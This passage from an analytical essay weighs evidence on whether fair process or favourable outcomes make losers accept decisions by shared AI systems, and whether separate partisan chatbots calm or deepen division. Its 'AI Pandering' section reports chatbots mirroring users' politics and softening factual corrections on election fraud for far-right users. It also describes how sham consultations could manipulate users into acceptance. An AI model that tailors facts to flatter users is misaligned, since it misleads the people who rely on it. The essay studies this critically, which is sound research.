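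This produced four groups of 42 to 48 people. One had both the interview and the display, one only the interview, one only the display, and one neither. The table shows the display's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| What participants reported | Effect of the display |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 |
| Trust | 0.71 |
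| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 |

The first two effects are large. The last two are smaller and less certain, with p-values of 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants who saw the display also considered other people more rational and more worthy of respect, but did not become more curious about them or more willing to talk to them. Their opinions on the policies did not measurably change, so they became more accepting without being persuaded, as losers' consent requires.

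The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but weakened the display's effect on trust. In the researchers' model, the 0.71 increase in trust applies to people who had not been interviewed. For those who had, the increase was only 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees had put more into the process and so felt more resentment when they lost. If so, a developer who asks members of a minority to explain their views at length and then overrules them may lose much of the goodwill the developer hoped to gain.

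That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers recruited the interviewees first and invited them back, then found new people for the groups without an interview. People who sign up for a long interview and return a week later may already care more about politics.

All the interviewees had also agreed to talk to an AI and share their recordings, which many people might refuse to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a public discussion, and expected it to be worse, when they learned that AI would be part of it (an "AI-penalty"). People who saw AI as risky reacted more negatively, so an AI interviewer might put off the people most alienated from AI.

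### Why the Swedish and American findings can both be true

The Swedish and American experiments do not necessarily disagree about how much process matters. Fulay and colleagues never varied the result. Every participant lost, so the experiment cannot show how much a win would have raised trust. If a win would have raised it by 1.4 standard deviations, the result would have had twice the effect of the display, the same ratio as in Sweden.

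The two teams also emphasised different reactions, which matters because a person can trust a process more and still object to following its decision. Esaiasson and his co-authors asked how willing people were to accept and comply with a decision. The closest measure in the American experiment is willingness to comply, which rose by about half as much as trust.

The comparison behind the 0.71 also strongly favored the display. The comparison group saw neither the interview nor the display. They voted, learned that they had lost, and got almost no explanation. Fulay and colleagues concede that this condition may have been artificially weak for measuring how connected people felt, and the same could be true of trust. One participant in it said they would have believed the result more if they had seen a percentage. A simple table of votes might therefore have produced much of the increase without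 any life stories, but the experiment couldn't separate the effects of the display's parts.

Finally, the Swedish figures average winners and losers together. If Brockner and Wiesenfeld are right that a fair process matters more to losers, the figures understate its effect on them.

### Reassurance without influence

Trust rose in the American experiment even though participants could not have changed the result, which the researchers had fixed in advance. To make each defeat believable, the researchers showed each participant mostly profiles of people who took the opposite side on a $30 minimum wage.

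One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but decided that the display was genuine after hearing their own recording among the profiles. The display did feature real people, but the balance of opinion among them was artificial.

This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but a company could do something similar to its users. It could settle a contested default, collect moving interviews from people on both sides, and show the interviews to the losers as part of the decision. The losers might then feel respected and stop objecting to a process that gave them no say. The legal scholar Robert MacCoun has warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

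A company that judged its consultation by how much participants trusted it afterwards might also mislead itself, keeping the parts that made people feel good and dropping those that gave them influence. Participants' trust is therefore poor evidence that a process is trustworthy. A better test, which Mushkani recommends for cities, is whether the process changes anything. In the Habermas Machine, for example, participants' critiques at least went into the next draft.

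A sham consultation may not keep users reassured. The decision has already gone against them, and if they discover the sham, they also have a new reason to distrust the people who made it.

### When a platform or employer makes the ruling

Evidence on content moderation agrees more closely with the Swedish experiments. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed contested posts to 93 American Facebook users. For each post, they told the users whether it had stayed up or come down and said the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They randomly varied both the process and the result, as Esaiasson and his co-authors did.

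Participants rated the legitimacy of each process on a scale spanning 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Agreement with the decision mattered more. Each step up a five-point scale of agreement added almost 1.9 points, so people who completely agreed rated the process about 7.4 points higher than people who completely disagreed.

Juries of users did no better than algorithms, which gives developers reason to doubt that public panels will be popular. Many participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions. If fair procedures comforted losers in particular, they should have softened the effect of disagreement. None of the processes noticeably did so, but 93 people are too few to rule out such an effect. The participants were also bystanders judging other people's posts. People whose own posts were removed might care more about how the platform treated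 them, or more about getting the posts back.

People say they want a right to appeal. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary AI hiring systems. Adding an appeal to a human made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Letting applicants ask for a human from the start added 13 points, and an independent check for bias added 7. Giving a human the final decision added 27 points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% of qualified applicants to 10%.

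Wang and colleagues also tested why people want an appeal. If people want it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more in a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants than in one that wrongly rejects 10%. But the value of an appeal hardly changed with the error rate, which suggests that applicants value it partly for its own sake. They may also have doubted that appeals against a bad system would work, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate.

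The job seekers were choosing before anyone had rejected them, and people who have already lost seem harder to satisfy. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) had people contest unfavourable moderation decisions through several kinds of appeal. None of the appeals made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel more in control. Many participants objected to the purpose of moderation or the use of automation, which an appeal about one post could not settle.

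*AppealMod* (2023) points out that these participants were dealing with imaginary cases and that their appeals could not change the result. The experiment is therefore a poor test of real appeals, but it does show that a chance to complain didn't reassure people when it had no effect. False reassurance is thus harder to produce than the American voting experiment might suggest. The display in that experiment gave people something to listen to and a reason for the result, while an unsuccessful appeal may give them neither.

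### An experiment with a shared chatbot

To learn whether the process or the results matter more in a shared AI system, researchers would have to vary the two separately and let people keep using the system afterwards. If they fixed the results in advance, every consultation would be a sham. They could instead vary the results by changing who shares a chatbot with whom.

Suppose researchers recruit several thousand people who disagree about ten of a chatbot's default behaviors, including how it responds to religious fasting. They record everyone's preferences in a questionnaire, then form communities of ten that each share one chatbot, with six people on one side of the disputes and four on the other. They randomly assign a devout participant to a community where she is in either the majority or the minority. They also randomly assign each community to one of four arrangements.

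| | Majority wins every default | Minority wins four of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set the defaults from the questionnaire | No say and no wins | Wins without a say |
| Members debate, vote and can reopen decisions | A say without wins | A say and wins |

The most informative comparison is between minorities that have a say in decisions but never win and minorities that win some decisions without having a say. The first group should be more willing to stay if process matters more than results, and less willing if results matter more. Researchers would need to account for the possibility that debate changes some people's minds and therefore the results.

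Researchers should watch what people do as well as what they report. Participants could have the option of switching to a slightly less useful chatbot, so that leaving means giving something up. The number who leave would need careful interpretation. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people who dealt repeatedly with an AI lender were as willing to continue when it was unfair as when it was fair, perhaps because they wanted the loans. Researchers could also record whether losers keep rating answers and obey a rule they voted against. Some of the communities studied should have no alternative chatbot, to represent systems people can't opt out of, such as a police force's AI.

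The experiment would need to be much larger than the American one. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, the increase in willingness to comply, requires about 270 people. Testing whether process affects losers that much more than winners requires about 1,100, and more if people share a community and influence one another. The experiment should also last for months, since resentment and trust may both build slowly.

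The opening questionnaire should ask which defaults people see as moral questions. If devout participants leave under all four arrangements whenever they lose on those questions, neither a fair hearing nor a share of other decisions would be enough to keep them, and the remaining option would be to give them their own system.

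## Whether separate AI systems calm or deepen division

A devout community with its own AI system would no longer have to accept the majority's default on fasting. But its members would still share hospitals, police and elections with everyone else, and separate systems might make it easier or harder to agree with outsiders on how to run them.

Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape their own AI's norms, and expect people to live together more peacefully if they don't have to agree on everything. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* argues instead that openly conservative chatbots will further polarise people who already get their information from separate sources.

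Separate AI systems could both calm and deepen division, because groups can have separate norms without having separate facts. A church assistant that helps with long fasts does little harm to outsiders. But if two groups' chatbots give them different accounts of whether an election was secure, the losers may reject the result, since their consent depends on believing that the election was fair.

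A shared system can also give opponents a common starting point. In two experiments on simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* found that AI summaries raised the quality of people's comments and brought their wording closer to the summary, but people took less part in the discussion.

### How far users have separated

Republicans and Democrats in the United States use chatbots at almost the same rate. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used them, counting independents with the party they lean towards (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Use varied far more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 or over.

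Most people who use chatbots also use the same few products. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. Pew did not publish these figures by party, but the market research firm EMI Research Solutions reports that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT. This evidence is thin, but it gives no sign that Republicans or Democrats have abandoned ChatGPT.

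AI use in the workplace follows a similar pattern. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans often used AI in their jobs in early 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education, and among workers in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more. Democrats are more likely to have jobs where AI is useful. Opinions may be separating faster than behaviour, since a 4.2-point gap has opened between the parties in the share of workers who fear losing their jobs to AI.

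People can still switch chatbots for political reasons. Days after Pew finished its survey, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on a classified Pentagon network, while Anthropic declined a similar arrangement. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day and downloads of Claude rose 51%. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some of those leaving also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Donald Trump.

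This exit seems to have had little effect on which AI tools people prefer. In YouGov's (2026) surveys of which tool people like best, ChatGPT's share fell by 5.9 points between February and July, while Claude's rose by only 0.8 and Gemini's by 6.8. If politics had driven most of the change, Claude should have gained more. ChatGPT was still well ahead in July, when 33.7% of recent AI users preferred it and 18.2% preferred Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*.

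Party affiliation is a poor proxy for the groups most likely to want their own AI. Democrats and Republicans each win national elections regularly, so neither is a persistent minority. A small religious community could have stopped using the big chatbots entirely without changing any of these figures.

### How different the alternatives are

A group that wants a different AI may find the alternatives much like the one it left. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested six models for the Washington Post on about 30 political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and Schaul recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

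The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude and 40% for Grok. Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time. The results for Arya and Grok are surprising because Arya belongs to Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises its "Christian values and conservative principles", and Elon Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model but still gave left-leaning ones more often.

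The 30-word limit exaggerated the slant, at least for the two retested models. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the experiment and removed its restrictions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions about style at all | 34% | 9% |
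| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

A question was excluded as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which few people in either party support.

An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. Even in the last version of the test, AI judges placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least slightly left of centre, though only 11% were solidly left. They judged 81% of Claude's answers to be even-handed. The replication did not include Grok or Arya, so their scores might also change under more natural conditions.

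Arya looked very different in an earlier test. Brookings gave seven chatbots two multiple-choice political quizzes, and Arya came out as the most conservative. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot rated both at 50 or declined to answer. But Arya changed its answer to 42.5% of the questions when asked again. The results may differ because the two tests used different questions and perhaps different versions of the model. Or Gab may have trained Arya to pick conservative options without changing much of what it writes when it has to produce its own argument.

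Truth Social, Trump's social network, has a chatbot that is conservative mainly in its sources. It runs on the search engine Perplexity and cited a handful of conservative outlets in reply to every question, yet its answers to a political quiz placed it on the left. Small groups will probably also struggle to get a model that shares their views, because few can afford to train one from scratch. A community that adapts another developer's model may change its name and tone but keep most of that developer's assumptions.

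For now, the AI systems available to Americans differ less from each other than their advertising suggests. That is bad news for groups that want an AI with their own values, but somewhat reassuring for people who fear that each party will soon have its own version of reality.

### Different answers from the same chatbot

People can also receive different accounts of the world from the same chatbot, because it adapts to whoever is talking to it. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) examined how far ChatGPT and Grok do this. The researchers had another AI model play five kinds of American, from a populist on the far right to an activist on the far left. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with each chatbot, arguing for their views without ever naming their ideology.

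The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. The researchers then asked factual questions in the same session. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Investigators found no evidence of this. ChatGPT answered with a clear "no" more than 85% of the time after talking to a liberal or a centrist, but about 60% to 70% of the time after talking to someone on the far right. Most of the other answers mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that there was no good evidence.

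The difference in wording is small, but the question matters a great deal for losers' consent. The users who most doubted that they had lost fairly got the softest correction.

ChatGPT did not tailor every answer to the user. In the study, it almost always answered no when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and it attributed global warming to human activity whatever the user's politics. Chatbots may hedge only where they can do so without saying something plainly false.

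Bisbee and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound, because the simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. The simulated users also decided themselves when the chatbot's answers had come to match their views, and then ended the conversation with a code word.

To see whether real users get similar treatment, the researchers analysed 7,674 political conversations between people and older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to 1 (all conservative terms, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 higher. So ChatGPT picks up users' political language, but using someone's words doesn't mean endorsing their beliefs. The data also provide little evidence about how it treats committed conservatives, because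 the researchers found only three users who called themselves conservative.

### Chatbots that pull people towards the centre

A simulation in the Financial Times seems to contradict this. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 topics from a large American election survey with simulated users, half of whom had political views based on those of real Americans. He concluded that every chatbot draws people away from the extremes. According to Hvylya's summary of the article, Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides moved towards the centre even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

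The simulation calculated changes of opinion rather than observing them. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, pointed out in UnHerd (2026) that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of the user's initial view (80%) and the chatbot's reply (20%). With that formula, a hardliner moves towards the centre whenever the chatbot's reply is more moderate than their own view.

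The formula helps show how both studies could be right. Suppose opinions run from −10 on the far left to 10 on the far right, with two hardliners at −8 and 8 and two moderates at −1 and 1. The figures below are invented, except for the 80–20 weights.

| What the chatbots say | Where the hardliners end up | Where the moderates end up |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears the same answer, at 0 | −6.4 and 6.4 | −0.8 and 0.8 |
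| Each user hears an answer halfway between 0 and their own view | −7.2 and 7.2 | −0.9 and 0.9 |
| The left uses a chatbot at −3 and the right uses one at 3 | −7.0 and 7.0 | −1.4 and 1.4 |

In the second row, the chatbot panders to both hardliners and tells them different things, as in the audit. They still move closer together, as in the Financial Times simulation, though less than if they heard the same answer. In the third row, which shows separate systems, the hardliners still become more moderate, but the moderates drift apart. Since there are usually more moderates than hardliners, separate chatbots could divide a society even while making its hardliners more moderate.

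Real people may not follow this formula. A man who suspects that an election was stolen might take a hedged answer as confirmation and become more certain. He might also ignore the chatbot, or tell his friends only about the parts he liked. Simulated users can't show which of these reactions is most common, because they have no friends, no memory of past arguments and no stake in the result.

Experiments with real voters show only that chatbots can change minds when instructed to. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot built to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Most chatbots have no such instructions, and most people rarely ask them about politics. In Pew's survey, 13% of adults said they got news from chatbots.

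### What happened after platform bans

Social media has a longer record of groups leaving a shared system for their own, but most of the research covers people who were banned from a platform.

In 2015 Reddit, a site of thousands of discussion forums, banned several of them for harassment. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two of the banned forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and one to racism. Many members left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the Reddit forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

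In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was made up of Trump supporters and the other of "incels", men who resent women for their lack of sexual success. The new sites had fewer posts, active members and newcomers than the old forums. But the Trump supporters' language became more hostile and showed more signs of radicalisation, while the incels' language showed no such clear change.

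In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), Shiza Ali and colleagues matched accounts that Twitter or Reddit had suspended with the same people's accounts on Gab, the network that now offers Arya. After they were suspended, these people posted more, and more abusively, on Gab, though their potential audience was smaller.

Separation thus seems to have protected the people who stayed while making some of those who left angrier. If the same happened with AI, the majority would have less conflict over the shared chatbot but would face a smaller, more hostile group outside it.

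The comparison probably makes separate AI systems look worse than they would be. Reddit banned these communities for their hostility, and the ban gave them a fresh grievance. By contrast, a church that sets up an assistant for its members has chosen to leave and may never have been hostile. Forum members also compete for one another's approval, which can reward the angriest posts, while someone asking a chatbot about a religious fast has no audience. The banned communities would most resemble a group that left because developers kept refusing its requests, and whose members then met mainly through their own system.

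### The demand for one neutral AI

The US government has instead favoured making the shared systems neutral, so that nobody has a political reason to leave. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover what companies offer the public, but a developer that sells the same model to the government and the public might find it easier to change the model for everyone.

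A year later the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy that went further. The New Republic reports that under this policy, companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud. The public had until 31 July 2026 to comment. Because the policy targets undisclosed objectives, an openly conservative chatbot such as Arya would seem to be safe. The proposal could therefore encourage separate, clearly labelled systems as well as neutral ones.

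Many Americans want chatbots to be neutral. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked a representative sample of 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to contested questions. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they saw as unslanted above those that favoured their own side. Even Democrats thought most of the major models leaned left. If people's choices match these ratings, a balanced shared chatbot could keep most users from wanting a partisan one. But viewers who say they want balanced news sometimes watch partisan channels, so the ratings may overstate how loyal users would be to a balanced chatbot.

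Neutrality is hard to define, and whoever defines it has considerable power. Brookings notes that the executive order classifies ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A Black user who regards systemic racism as a fact would be overruled by that definition, and might see the "neutral" chatbot as belonging to the government. Gemini's even-handed approach overrules people too. It was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering other countries, which many people would rather it left out.

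Distrust of the government as the enforcer of neutrality could also undo the benefit. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between 2024 and 2026, to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Pew asked about regulation in general, not this order, but the two parties moved in opposite directions after the presidency changed hands. If people trust a neutrality rule only while their own party is in power, the rule won't keep the other party's supporters in a shared system for long.

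A neutral chatbot would also do little to help a small group whose concerns aren't about party politics. The woman who wants help with her fast doesn't need equal space for Democratic and Republican views.

### Evidence from real users

With users' consent, researchers could link AI companies' existing records of who uses which chatbot to surveys of those users' politics and religion, repeated over several years. That would show whether groups are separating onto different chatbots and whether people's views change before or after they switch. February 2026 was a good opportunity for such a study, when many people left ChatGPT within days for a reason unrelated to the quality of its answers. But those who left were probably angrier to begin with, so comparing them with those who stayed would not isolate the effect of the new chatbot.

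Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could give people from opposed groups several months of free access to one of three chatbots: one that gives everybody the same answers, one that adapts to each user, or one whose defaults the user's community has chosen. The community version should come in two forms. One would vary only its advice about how to live, and the other would also vary its news sources. If the first form calmed people and the second divided them, developers could let communities shape the advice about how to live while giving everyone the same factual answers.

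At the end of the study, the researchers should bring the groups back together to make a real decision that binds them all, such as how to spend a shared sum of money. They could then see whether people who had used separate systems could still agree on basic facts, and whether the losers kept to the result. Surveys of how much participants like their opponents would not be enough, since people can feel friendlier towards a group they no longer have to deal with.
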